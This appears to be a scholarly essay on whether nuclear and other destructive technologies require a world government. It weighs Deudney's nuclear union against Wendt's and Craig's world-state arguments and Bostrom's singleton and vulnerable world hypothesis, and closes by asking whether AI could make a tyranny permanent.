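The union would have no general enforcer. Its members would instead write the same restrictions, such as shared authority over nuclear use, into their own constitutions. Heads of government would lose part of their immunity, so a court could try a president or a general who broke the rules. The American Union similarly arrested individual smugglers instead of making war on a state, but in this union the arrests would depend on police whom the members controlled.

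Defence against foreigners is only one reason why governments concentrate power. Tokugawa Japan is a good test of this. It also lies outside the Western tradition, to which Inoguchi (2008), reviewing *Bounding Power*, thinks Deudney gives too much weight. For about two centuries after 1640 the shoguns had almost no foreign enemies, but they feared the regional lords, so they required them to spend alternate years in the capital and to leave their families there permanently as hostages.

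Deudney can fairly answer that the Tokugawa family had won its position in a civil war and wanted to keep it, so Japan does not show what a union founded by agreement would need. But the lords' armies would have been dangerous to any central government, however it began. The absence of foreign threats helps only if no member of the union is strong enough to pose a similar threat.

### Rebellion

The pre-1861 American Union stopped being a negarchy when it fought a war against its own members. The small federal army grew to around a million men, and Lincoln allowed it to hold suspects without trial. The secession of eleven states concentrated power as effectively as a foreign attack would have.

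Deudney has two ways to avoid this outcome. One is to limit the union's rules to nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and similar technologies, and leave ordinary armies and police with the states. An armed revolt in one province would then be a matter for the national government there, and the union would have no reason to raise troops. But wars with ordinary weapons would remain possible, and a government losing one would be strongly tempted to rebuild its nuclear weapons.

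The other is to let members leave. In 2007 Deudney wrote of a "fully nonhierarchical, fully republican, world federal government", a phrase that Craig quotes. By 2024 he wanted the union to be "confederal, not federal". A right to withdraw would have removed the legal quarrel that divided Americans in 1861. But a state may leave a nuclear union in order to arm. The remaining members would then have to accept this, rearm themselves, or use force to prevent it, for which they would need an army after all.

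The argument about outside enemies works best once weapons are scarce. While several members still have hundreds of warheads, each of those members is as dangerous to the union as a foreign power.

### Secret rearmament

Deudney would begin with highly enriched uranium and plutonium, because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without one or the other. He notes that the world's stock would fit in a high school gymnasium and emits detectable radiation. Governments would declare their entire stocks, stop making plutonium and then reduce the total.

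The small volume helps inspectors guard the material they know about, but it also makes material easier to hide. The world has roughly 550 tonnes of separated plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check civilian nuclear plants, treats eight kilograms as enough for a bomb. Even if declarations were accurate to within 1 per cent, up to 5.5 tonnes could be missing, enough for almost 700 bombs. Old factory records are often less accurate than that, so even an honest government could have trouble proving that it had hidden nothing.

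Deudney rejects both a world guardian force with a nuclear monopoly and the destruction of all remaining nuclear capacity. He expects nuclear states to resist either. He prefers to rely on defended sites where members could rebuild weapons. Suppose there were forty such sites and destroying each took two warheads. A government with twenty hidden warheads could destroy only ten sites, and the other members would rebuild at the remaining thirty, so it would need eighty hidden warheads to prevent any response.

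This gives governments less to gain from rearming secretly without giving anyone a monopoly, and it is the best part of the design. But a government with twenty warheads could still threaten twenty cities during the weeks that rebuilding takes. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped invent the theory of arms control, raised another objection in 2009. He expected countries in a world without nuclear weapons to keep plans for rebuilding them quickly, so every crisis could become a race to rebuild first. A government that saw its rival's technicians enter a rebuilding site would have to decide whether they were doing maintenance or starting to build weapons.

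The danger of the race depends on how much the winner gains. If the sites are hard enough to destroy, a government that finishes a week late loses little and can wait for the inspectors' report. If they are vulnerable, it faces the same temptation to strike first as the owner of a vulnerable missile. Protecting the sites well is therefore more important than keeping very few warheads, although disarmament campaigners usually stress the number. The union could meet this requirement without concentrated war powers, provided members actually rebuilt when they found a violation.

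### Emergency powers

Rulers can also gain war powers by announcing an emergency. On 28 February 1933, the day after an arsonist set fire to the German parliament, President Hindenburg suspended civil liberties at Hitler's request. The official reason was a communist uprising, but no foreign army was threatening Germany. In South America, where wars between states became rare after the 1930s, several armies seized power to fight internal enemies. The military government that ruled Argentina from 1976 to 1983 killed at least 9,000 people, but human rights groups put the number near 30,000.

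These cases count against the idea that governments become harmless when foreign enemies disappear, but less against Deudney's design. Hitler already controlled much of the police, and the Argentine generals had an army, which Argentina kept partly because of its rivalry with Chile and Brazil. If an official of a union without troops declared an emergency, he would have nobody to carry out his orders. The danger would begin when frightened members lent him their forces, as most of the Northern governors did when Lincoln called for militia in 1861. The founders of a union could require each member to renew such a loan every few months, but members might not dare to refuse.

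The most likely emergency in a nuclear union would be the theft of a bomb or of enough material to make one. Finding it would require secret searches, wiretaps and quick arrests, the very powers republicans fear. Deudney recognises that measures against terrorism erode individual rights. He would leave policing to national authorities under uniform standards, so the union itself would not acquire a secret police, though its member states might. His design makes a world tyranny less likely, but people would still have to rely on their national constitutions for protection against their own governments.

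### What would count against the theory

Deudney says in the Theory Talks interview that he is mainly asking what people have to do to be secure, given the weapons that exist, rather than explaining the past or predicting the future. This distinction is reasonable, because people don't always do what security requires. The Chinese states that were fighting one another in the third century BC ended up under an emperor, even though mutual restraint might have been safer. But a claim about what security requires can still be false, and some evidence bears on it.

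Small societies provide the most direct support. When the Somali state collapsed in 1991, armed clans in the north-west had to live next to one another without a common power. Their elders held a series of peace conferences and by 1993 had agreed on a government in which elders formed one of the two chambers of parliament. Clan militias fought again between 1994 and 1996, and further conferences ended the fighting. No clan conquered the rest, and the region, which calls itself Somaliland, has since been much safer than the south. The clans left an anarchy with intense violence interdependence by binding one another. Unlike the nuclear powers, however, they knew one another, shared a religion and had customary law to build on.

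Britain and France are a more difficult case for Deudney. Both have had nuclear weapons since 1960 and could destroy each other's cities, and no authority above them controls those weapons. On his definitions they are in a first anarchy, yet almost nobody in London fears a French attack. Liberals would say that democracies do not fight one another. According to Vargas, Deudney attributes the apparent success of that theory to the small number of democracies in the past. This explanation was better in 1950 than after 1990, because democracies became far more numerous and clear cases of war between them remained hard to find. He could instead say that British and French people are safe only as long as both countries keep their present kind of government. That would save his claim, but it would mean that a country's domestic institutions and friendships matter a good deal, even where violence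 interdependence is intense.

The link between outside danger and hierarchy is easier to test, because countries differ in how much danger they face. If the link is strong, free governments should seldom survive next to a powerful enemy. South Korea became a democracy in 1987 with a hostile army less than an hour's drive from its capital. Vargas reports that Deudney credits American power with the survival of republics in the twentieth century. That could explain South Korea, where American troops were stationed, but Finland is harder to explain this way. It fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944, then lived beside it for over forty years without an American alliance, and it held free elections throughout. Outside danger evidently makes hierarchy more likely but not unavoidable.

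Deudney makes one fairly definite prediction, that republics will become more hierarchical to protect themselves if states fail to build joint controls over weapons of mass destruction. Vargas connects this with changes in the United States after the attacks of September 2001, such as wider surveillance and detention without trial. The record of the nuclear democracies gives the prediction mixed support. In Britain and France, as in the United States, one person can order the use of nuclear weapons without a vote in parliament. But both countries have kept competitive elections and independent courts in the more than sixty years since they built the bomb. No one can judge whether the prediction has failed until a defender says how much more hierarchy to expect, and by when.

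Deudney's central claim, that nuclear-armed states in anarchy are insecure, is the hardest to test. Another century without nuclear war would weigh against it, while a nuclear war would support it, but too late for the evidence to be useful. Deudney concedes in the interview that nobody has good grounds for confidently estimating how likely nuclear weapons are to be used or what would follow. This uncertainty weakens his position as much as Waltz's. He can still argue for caution because the possible loss is enormous, but caution also applies to dismantling a deterrence system that has so far held.

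Deudney also concedes that leaving anarchy on a world scale is "essentially unprecedented" and that the best of the older theory offers little guidance on it. Inoguchi complains that *Bounding Power* does not make clear how people would get from the present system to a world government without much violence or a rigid hierarchy, both of which Deudney argues they should avoid. He asks how anyone would persuade the nuclear states to give up their weapons, and whether the United States would go first. Deudney partly answered this in 2024 by suggesting that states without nuclear weapons could begin by themselves. They could teach schoolchildren about the effects of nuclear war and have their leaders swear publicly to keep the union's rules, and could then press the nuclear states to join. These early members would have no nuclear weapons to give up, so their success would be little evidence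 that the nuclear states could follow.

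## The case for a world state against Deudney, 2003 to 2019

Deudney's union would have no force able to overpower a member that broke its rules. Alexander Wendt and Campbell Craig agree with him that nuclear weapons have made anarchy too dangerous, but they think only a world state can deal with a great power that refuses restraint. Wendt, a political scientist, expects such a state to emerge whether or not anyone plans it. Craig thinks that governments would have to agree to create it, and that Deudney's alternative to both anarchy and a world state cannot work.

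### Wendt's inevitable world state

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence in a society. He gives the state four features. It has a monopoly of force, meaning that those who control its armed forces cannot decide to use them independently of one another. Its subjects accept its rule as right. It is sovereign, because it alone may enforce the law. It can act as a single agent, because its members think of themselves as a "we" and will put the group's decisions above their own judgement.

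A world state of this kind could be decentralized. Wendt would leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members. It could even rely on national armies, as NATO does, as long as it had a central procedure for commanding them. The table compares this world state with Deudney's nuclear union.

| Feature | World state | Nuclear union |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly of force | No army may act independently of the others | Nobody keeps nuclear weapons ready for use, but states keep their ordinary armies |
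| Legitimacy | Everyone accepts its rule as right | Members consent to the rules and may leave |
| Sovereignty | It alone may enforce the law | Members enforce matching rules through their own courts and police |
| Single agency | It acts for a worldwide "we" | Several authorities must agree before anyone uses a nuclear weapon |

Wendt thinks the European Union is already close to being a state of this sort in its own region, which seems too generous. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* points out that EU members still make their own decisions about defence, and that the EU could not stop Britain from joining the Iraq war.

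Wendt's argument that a world state is coming begins with Deudney's account of how more destructive weapons enlarge the area that needs a common government. Deudney treats new technology as coming from outside the state system, so he claims only that integration is probable. Wendt thinks anarchy itself drives the technology. A frightened government arms itself, its neighbours arm in response, and all of them look for better weapons because a technical lead could win a war.

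Wendt does not think that fear of these weapons is enough to bring about a world state. Following the philosopher Gregory Kavka, he argues that nuclear-armed states can deter one another, so they may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. He also finds a gap in Hobbes's argument. It gives people a reason to obey an existing state, but people who distrust one another may never create one, even if all would be safer under it.

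Wendt fills this gap with the struggle for recognition, an idea from the German philosopher Hegel. People and groups want others to acknowledge their independent standing, and they will fight those who deny it. Hegel thought that a master gets little satisfaction from his slaves' respect, because only freely given acknowledgement is worth having. Wendt expects the same struggle to push states towards treating one another as members of one community. Shannon and Wendt (2005) divide the process into five stages: a Hobbesian system of states, a society of states, a world society, a system of collective security and a world state. Wendt argues that the system will remain unstable until great powers are accountable for their use of force.

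Explanations like this are teleological, meaning that they explain a process by the end towards which it moves. One of Wendt's examples is a puppy, which does not try to become a dog but will become one unless it falls ill or dies. In *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Vaughn Shannon (2005) criticizes Wendt for treating the world state as inevitable and objects that teleology denies people's ability to choose. Wendt holds that people can choose how they reach a world state and how quickly, but on his theory they cannot avoid it for ever.

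Wendt lacks the kind of evidence biologists have about puppies. They have watched many grow up, but there is only one world system and, as he concedes, it has not reached its end. He cites an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. But the United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, partly because colonies wanted recognition as separate nations. The same wish helped break the Soviet Union into fifteen states in 1991.

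Carneiro's figures on the long decline in the number of political units are also a poor guide to the future, because they mostly reflect methods of forming states that no longer work on a global scale. In the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) says that states usually formed when one group became strong enough to subordinate its neighbours, or when several groups joined against an outside threat. Nuclear weapons have made it easier to destroy a great power but much harder to conquer one, and the planet has no outside enemy.

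The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* calls Wendt "somewhat of an outlier" among theorists. But a world state could be necessary even if it is not inevitable. Wendt writes that the key problem for any weaker arrangement is "unauthorized violence by rogue Great Powers", and Craig builds his case against Deudney on this remark.

### Stopping a rogue great power

Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* and Deudney's *Going Critical: Toward a Modified Nuclear One Worldism* appeared in the same journal issue in 2019. Nuclear one-worldism is the view that people can survive nuclear weapons only by changing the political order of the whole world. In *The nuclear condition in the twenty-first century*, the issue's editors, Beardsworth, Behr and Luke (2019), note that Craig and Deudney propose different political arrangements "in disagreement with each other". The editors also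 leave open the possibility that nobody can govern nuclear weapons.

Of Wendt's four features, Craig concentrates on the monopoly of war-making weapons and everyone's acceptance of it. He argues that a world government without that monopoly could not make a nuclear power obey its laws. If Russia invaded the Baltic states, for example, the world government would have to give in or go to war, and eventually a conflict of this kind would destroy that government.

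Deudney replies that all states would depend on the union for their security, so a state that broke the union's rules would endanger its own protection. The union's task would also be narrow, since Deudney does not ask it to prevent wars fought with ordinary weapons.

Within these limits, the reply is quite good. A leader who wanted to launch a nuclear attack would first have to get past the monitors, the shared authority over nuclear use, and the threat of prosecution, while the other members rebuilt their own weapons. A determined government might still succeed, but it would need many accomplices and would lose most of the advantage of surprise.

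Craig's monopoly also would not help against the great powers that have nuclear weapons now. A world state would acquire the monopoly only after Russia, China and the United States had handed over their arsenals, and until then it could not coerce them any more than Deudney's union could. Its advantage over the union would be that, once it had the monopoly, it could act against a province that built nuclear weapons while the province's arsenal was still small, without waiting for other governments to agree.

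Deudney's reply fails for wars fought with conventional weapons. Ukraine inherited almost two thousand Soviet strategic warheads in 1991, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine sent the warheads to Russia, and in 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Deudney's union would be fairer, since Russia would also have to dismantle its nuclear weapons, but its army would still be much larger than those of most of its neighbours. A small state that fears invasion might reasonably refuse to join a union that removed everyone's nuclear weapons and left it to face that army alone.

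### Whether inspectors would become rulers

Craig thinks that if the union had enough power to stop a violator, it would become the hierarchy that Deudney wants to avoid. Like Morgenthau, he thinks that preventing secret rearmament requires the powers of a state. He therefore sees no stable position between a union too weak to keep the peace and an ordinary state.

Deudney tries to separate the power to gather information from the power to rule. He wants states to open their weapons laboratories to one another, as the physicist Niels Bohr proposed in 1950, and to conduct weapons tests jointly or publish the results. One of his models is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which keeps the continent free of weapons and lets the main parties inspect one another's stations without warning. They have done so for decades without an Antarctic government. However, Antarctica was an easy case because no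 state had an arsenal there to hide.

South Africa is a better test because it had built nuclear weapons. It dismantled its six bombs by 1991, admitted two years later that they had existed, and let international inspectors go wherever they asked. The inspectors could work without an army because the government wanted them to succeed.

Before 1991, inspectors visited the plants Iraq declared and missed a large secret programme to enrich uranium. They uncovered it only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had given them sweeping powers, backed by the threat of more force. Craig is right that inspecting an unwilling government depends on force. But in 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq because, they said, it was still hiding forbidden weapons, and searches afterwards found no stockpiles. A world state could make the same mistake about any of its provinces,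 and no other power would be able to object.

The use of force would not by itself make the union a hierarchy. If members had to assemble troops for each case and sent them home afterwards, nobody would rule over the members. This arrangement is weak because members might fail to assemble the troops. So Deudney can answer the charge that effective inspection must lead to hierarchy, but he cannot offer the guarantee against cheating that Craig wants.

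Craig cannot offer it either, for a reason Wendt gives in discussing Hobbes. The soldiers and police of a common power are armed and could attack one another, and no higher power protects them. In a world state, the officers who guarded the only nuclear weapons could use them to seize the government. Founders could divide control among several commands so that no general could do this alone, but then they would rely on mutual restraint, which Craig considers too weak to restrain great powers.

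### Russia, China and an American-led order

Craig also asks who would run the union. He expects today's illiberal governments to refuse an American-led order, as Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan. Craig thinks Deudney invites this suspicion. In *Democratic Internationalism*, Deudney and Ikenberry, both American, propose a strategy for their own country to deepen democracy globally and strengthen ties among democratic states. They want to rely on the "pull of success rather than the push of power".

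Craig sees two ways a liberal union could come to include everyone. Its supporters could wait for Russia and China to become liberal, but this is hard to reconcile with Deudney's claim that nuclear danger requires urgent change. Or the United States could seek enough nuclear superiority to force them to join. That would risk a nuclear war and, if it succeeded, would leave the United States as the unchecked ruler of the world.

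A union that Russia and China refused to join would be no solution, because it would have outside enemies. Craig argues that it would have to keep nuclear weapons under central command and remain ready to use them, roughly as the United States and its allies do now. Its relations with Russia and China would be those of ordinary rival powers. This is his most damaging point, because Deudney's assurance that a world government could do without dangerous war powers depends on every state belonging to it.

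Deudney can fairly deny that his union must be American. The strategy he wrote with Ikenberry concerns one country's foreign policy, and his nuclear proposals do not depend on it. In the 2016 interview he says that the United States has gone from leading the reform of world order to being "its major obstacle". The union's restrictions would also bind the United States, so a Chinese government that feared an American first strike would gain a good deal from a rule that kept American warheads dismantled.

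His best evidence that an illiberal state might accept such rules is Mikhail Gorbachev. According to Deudney, Gorbachev was the first leader of the most heavily armed nuclear state to adopt a strong form of nuclear one-worldism and act on it. Soviet theorists revised Marxism accordingly, making the human species, rather than the working class, the universal class whose interests mattered most. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. That summer his science adviser, Evgeny Velikhov, arranged for American scientists to set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

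This shows that Craig is wrong to treat the attitudes of illiberal powers as fixed, but not that a state can join the union while remaining illiberal, because Gorbachev was loosening censorship and soon afterwards allowed contested elections. Brezhnev is a better example of a Soviet leader who accepted arms limits without reforming, but the treaties he signed left the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads.

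A further difficulty is that some of the restraints Deudney proposes depend on independent courts. Constitutional limits on nuclear use and the threat of prosecuting leaders have some force where judges can rule against the government. In China the courts answer to the Communist Party, so such limits in its constitution would reassure few people in Washington. Inspectors can count dismantled warheads in any country, so the physical restraints could include Russia and China, but many of the legal ones would work only among states that already limit their own rulers.

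William Scheuerman, a political theorist, also finds the theory too American. He asks in the title of a 2010 article whether Deudney's neorepublicanism, his revival of republican ideas, is "one-world or America first". He agrees that nuclear weapons call for global reform, but in *The Realist Case for Global Reform* (2011) he turns to Morgenthau, Niebuhr and other realists of their generation, who thought that a lasting world government would need a world society to support it. People in different countries would first have to get used to cooperating and develop some loyalty to one another. Checks borrowed from the American Constitution could not create these habits and loyalties, since Americans in 1787 already shared a language, a legal tradition and the memory of a common war.

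Deudney partly recognises the need for loyalty, so he gives much attention to schools, oaths and ceremonies. He suggests that the members might occasionally explode a nuclear weapon together somewhere remote, with the responsible officials sitting as close as safety allowed. This might well frighten the officials, but shared fear is not the same as mutual trust. Switzerland is a more useful answer to Scheuerman. Its Protestant and Catholic cantons spoke several languages and had just fought each other when they adopted their federal constitution, and much of their common loyalty developed under it. However, they had already been allies for centuries, so Scheuerman's criticism remains a warning that a union of strangers would start with much less loyalty.

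Craig proposes that the great powers create a world state through political compromise, because they know that anarchy threatens them all. He asks whether the United States would disarm if Russian and Chinese officials dominated Deudney's regime, but that question is harder for Craig to answer, because a world state would have far more power than Deudney's union and it would matter more who controlled it. Governments willing to compromise on a world state would presumably also accept a union that required less of them. Craig also wrote when he could still describe American predominance as an opportunity for a new order. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, argues that the liberal international order has instead prioritized liberal internationalism and maintaining the existing nuclear arrangements.

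### A war to control the centre

Kenneth Waltz had warned in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that trying to create a world government could cause a war, and he called the prospect of such a government "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". He argued that a central agency must be strong enough to protect each state from the others. The more powerful the states, the more powerful the agency has to be, and the more each state will want to control it.

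German unification shows how this can happen. By the 1860s many Germans wanted a stronger national union than the loose confederation they had, and both Austria and Prussia were large enough to hope to lead it. Prussia defeated Austria in a seven-week war in 1866, then built the union on its own terms. The American states avoided such a contest in 1787, when no state was strong enough to subdue the others. A world state created in this century would look more like the German case, because the United States and China could each hope to dominate it and would fear that the other might.

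The warning counts heavily against Craig, whose world state would hold all the nuclear weapons. It counts less against Deudney's recent design, in which the centre would have almost nothing worth seizing, but an earlier version is more vulnerable. Luis Cabrera, who interviewed Deudney, mentions a proposal from *Bounding Power* for a global agency that would hold part of the launch codes and release it only under certain conditions. If one government controlled this agency, it could release the codes for its own missiles and withhold everyone else's. It would then have the only usable nuclear force in the world without building any more warheads.

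### Weighing war against tyranny

Craig concedes that a world state might become a tyranny, but he thinks that people should look for ways to prevent this and not give up the idea. Whether that is sensible depends on the size of both dangers. If the chance of a catastrophic war is p in each year and stays the same, the chance of at least one such war in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This comes to about 63 per cent over a century if the yearly chance is 1 per cent, and about 10 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. Nobody knows which yearly chance is closer to the truth.

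To compare war with tyranny, suppose that a catastrophic war is as bad as a hundred years of world tyranny. This exchange rate is only an illustration, and readers may prefer another. Suppose also, to make things easy for Craig, that a world state would abolish war completely. Let W be the chance of war during the century without a world state, t the chance that the world state becomes a tyranny, and D the number of years that the tyranny would last. Then the world state does less expected harm if

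tD < 100W.

The table gives the highest chance of tyranny at which a world state would still be the safer choice.

| Length of the tyranny | If the yearly chance of war is 1% | If the yearly chance of war is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | Any chance, even certainty | 19% |
| 200 years | 32% | 5% |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 1% |

Two people who agree about how bad war and tyranny are can therefore still disagree widely about whether to accept a world state. Someone who thinks that war is likely and that tyrannies soon collapse should accept one even if it is almost certain to become a tyranny. Someone who thinks that war is unlikely and that a world tyranny could last a thousand years should reject one unless the chance of tyranny is below 1 per cent.

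Waltz's warning about a war for control of a world state changes the result further. If the attempt to set one up carried a 10 per cent chance of such a war, the attempt alone would be about as dangerous as a century of anarchy at the lower yearly risk. At the higher yearly risk, it would be about as dangerous as ten years of anarchy, so the attempt could still be worth making.

There are reasons to expect a world tyranny to last. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* recounts Immanuel Kant's argument against a world state, which he rejected partly because its opponents would have nowhere to hide and no foreign supporters. The Soviet Union did fall in 1991 without an invasion, after its own leaders had lost confidence in it. But its citizens could compare their lives with those of people in the West, and the subjects of a world state would have no other country for such a comparison.

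War can have permanent effects too. The table counts the risk of war for only one century, but if nothing changed, a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent would add up to 63 per cent over a thousand years. The essay quotes the novelist Martin Amis's complaint that deterrence "can't last out the necessary timespan", which he put at roughly the remaining life of the sun. If the war killed everyone, treating it as equal to a hundred years of tyranny would greatly understate the harm, since people can recover from a tyranny that ends but not from extinction. Deudney thinks that a large nuclear war might kill everyone through its effects on the climate. Many scientists expect that some people would survive even a severe nuclear winter, in which case humanity could slowly recover.

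Suppose Deudney's union cut the yearly chance of war from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 26 per cent over the century, and had a 2 per cent chance of ending in tyranny. Suppose also that the world state abolished war but had a 10 per cent chance of tyranny. On the same scale, the union would be better only if a tyranny lasted more than about 320 years. If the yearly chance of war started at 0.1 per cent and the union cut it in the same proportion, that threshold would fall to about 37 years.

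The founders of a world state could try to shorten any tyranny by leaving national armies in place, as Wendt allows, so that the provinces could rise against a despot. But those armies would also let a province defy a lawful government, and Craig wants a world state to stop great powers from doing that.

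## Arguments for single control of dangerous technology, 2006 to 2026

Craig wanted a world state to control nuclear weapons, which only governments have built. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, considered inventions that might be just as destructive and much easier to make. He argued that surviving them might require a world authority able to compel any government, and police able to watch everyone. Several writers on artificial intelligence have since proposed that one state, coalition or agency control the most capable systems.

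### The singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005, published in a journal in 2006) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would both be singletons. A moral code might also qualify if its followers favoured one another so strongly that everyone else found it worthwhile to join, and the code then coordinated the whole world's behaviour.

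A binding global federation could be a singleton, but its common institutions would need to raise taxes, settle disputes between members and stop any member from leaving or arming against the rest. It could still have elections, independent courts and many different societies, since Bostrom allows a singleton to contain agents with widely different goals. Deudney's nuclear union would not qualify, because its members could leave and would keep their own armies.

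Calling an order a "singleton" means that one agency makes the final decisions, whether or not anything restrains that agency. But the definition excludes an important restraint that Madison wanted, state militias able to defeat a federal government that turned on its citizens. A singleton could not permit this, because armed members would threaten its supremacy. Its checks would have to come from voters, judges and officials who could change its policy or remove its leaders but could not overthrow it.

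Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could end arms races and other contests that participants can't safely quit on their own. He also notes that a bad singleton would not face the outside pressures that can correct a badly governed state today. Such a state may fall behind its rivals, its people may emigrate, and foreigners may intervene or offer a better example. He nevertheless thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, partly because human organisations have grown from bands into nation states and regional alliances. That extrapolation has the same weakness as Wendt's, since no earlier union had to include everyone.

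### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one so far by luck.

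Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found a way to make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, without plutonium or enriched uranium. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, governments might have closed physics departments, but students would have guessed why, and someone would have published the secret. After the first cities burned, governments might have banned glass, raided homes and executed people on the spot for owning forbidden materials.

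The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

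Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

| Vulnerability | How the damage happens | Bostrom's example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | A few people who want mass destruction can easily cause it | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Preventive policing in every country |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors gain by causing or risking mass destruction | Weapons that make a first strike safe | Global governance |
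| Type-2b | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
| Type-0 | People wrongly judge a technology to be safe | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth | More caution before anyone uses it |

The case for constant surveillance rests on Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which a technology makes it easy for individuals or small groups to cause mass destruction. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a technology whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each could destroy a city and police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 cities would still be lost. Police who stopped 99.9 per cent would still miss eight attackers, and one would be enough if a single attack could start a pandemic that killed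 billions.

Persuasion would not help much either. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of would-be attackers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed for a catastrophe could lie anywhere within a range of several powers of ten. Halving the number of would-be attackers reduces it by about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the range spans three to six powers of ten, this prevents the catastrophe in 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

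Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" to show what sufficient policing might look like. Everyone would wear one around the neck, and its cameras and microphones would transmit continuously. AI systems would flag suspicious behaviour for officers to review. He calculates that the system would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He adds that it would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. Governments might therefore have to build it beforehand and keep it in reserve, at the risk that a later tyrant would use it.

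Surveillance inside each country would be useless if attackers could work in a country whose government refused to take part. Bostrom therefore concludes that general protection also requires global governance. Under his vulnerable world hypothesis, this could come from strong international institutions or from one superpower dominant enough to impose its rules on everyone in an emergency. He does not recommend either course overall. He regards the hypothesis as an open question and wants people to weigh the dangers of surveillance and world government against the protection they might give.

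Bostrom's definition of devastation leaves out part of that balance. A world tyranny that kept its subjects alive and productive would not qualify, although many people would think it as bad. He also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, about extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A lasting tyranny could count under that version, but then the institutions that protect people from one catastrophe may bring about another.

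The argument for a single authority is also weaker for Type-2a than for Type-1. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make the problem of a safe first strike trivial, since it could prohibit destructive use. This leaves open how to obtain such governance over states that can already destroy one another, which is the question on which Craig and Deudney disagree. The ABM Treaty made a first strike less attractive for thirty years without a world authority. Bostrom also suspects that better domestic surveillance could make wars between states worse, because the bloodiest wars depended on governments that could tax, conscript and mobilise their people.

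Bostrom places a race to build superintelligent machines under Type-2a. A leading developer may have to choose between releasing a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a more reckless rival. If that is the main danger from AI, a few governments and companies have to be restrained. If AI also lets individuals make weapons of mass destruction, restraints among governments will be enough only if every government also polices its own territory.

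### Dark Skies and the option of giving a technology up

Bostrom asks how to make governments strong enough to control dangerous technologies. In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney instead asks which technologies people should forgo because they would create dangers such as a hierarchical world government. He focuses on space colonies and large structures in orbit, which many enthusiasts regard as insurance against disasters on Earth.

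Deudney thinks that no state on Earth is likely to regain the military advantage needed for world conquest, but that expansion into space could still lead to a world hierarchy. While writing the book, Deudney described three ways this could happen. A state that controlled the space around the Earth could shoot down everyone else's missiles and would in effect be sovereign over the planet. A huge orbital power station or climate shield would have military uses that someone would exploit, even if its builders meant it for peace. Independent colonies on Mars or the asteroids would give the Earth the outside enemy it now lacks, so a world government would need concentrated war powers after all.

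In *Not so dark skies*, published in The Space Review, Al Globus, a defender of space settlement, disputes the danger of tyranny. He argues that asteroids make poor weapons because attackers would have to divert them years in advance and could rarely choose the target. He also notes that North and South Korea faced similar dangers but developed opposite kinds of government, which is a fair objection to the idea that outside enemies inevitably produce tyranny. But Globus also argues that the threat of attack from orbit disappears if one body controls both the Earth and the space around it, and this is exactly the kind of body Deudney fears.

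Enforcing a ban on a technology also takes power. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* finds that the size of space installations would make a ban fairly easy to monitor, but asks what other governments would do if a great power broke it. *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, a reader's essay, complains that Deudney says too little about the coercion needed to keep people on Earth. So Deudney's preferred remedy faces the objection he raises against others, although it would be far less intrusive than Bostrom's because inspectors could watch for Mars rockets without entering people's homes.

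*Dark Skies* discusses AI only briefly. But the proposals for a decisive lead in AI assume that AI could restore on Earth the kind of military advantage that Deudney expected only from space.

### Could AI make a tyranny permanent?

The economist Bryan Caplan developed Kant's worry about an inescapable world despotism in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He observed that totalitarian governments have usually softened after a dictator's death, when successors doubted the system, and that comparison with freer countries encouraged these doubts. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25 per cent if it fell to one. These are guesses, but they show how much of the danger he attributed to having only one government.

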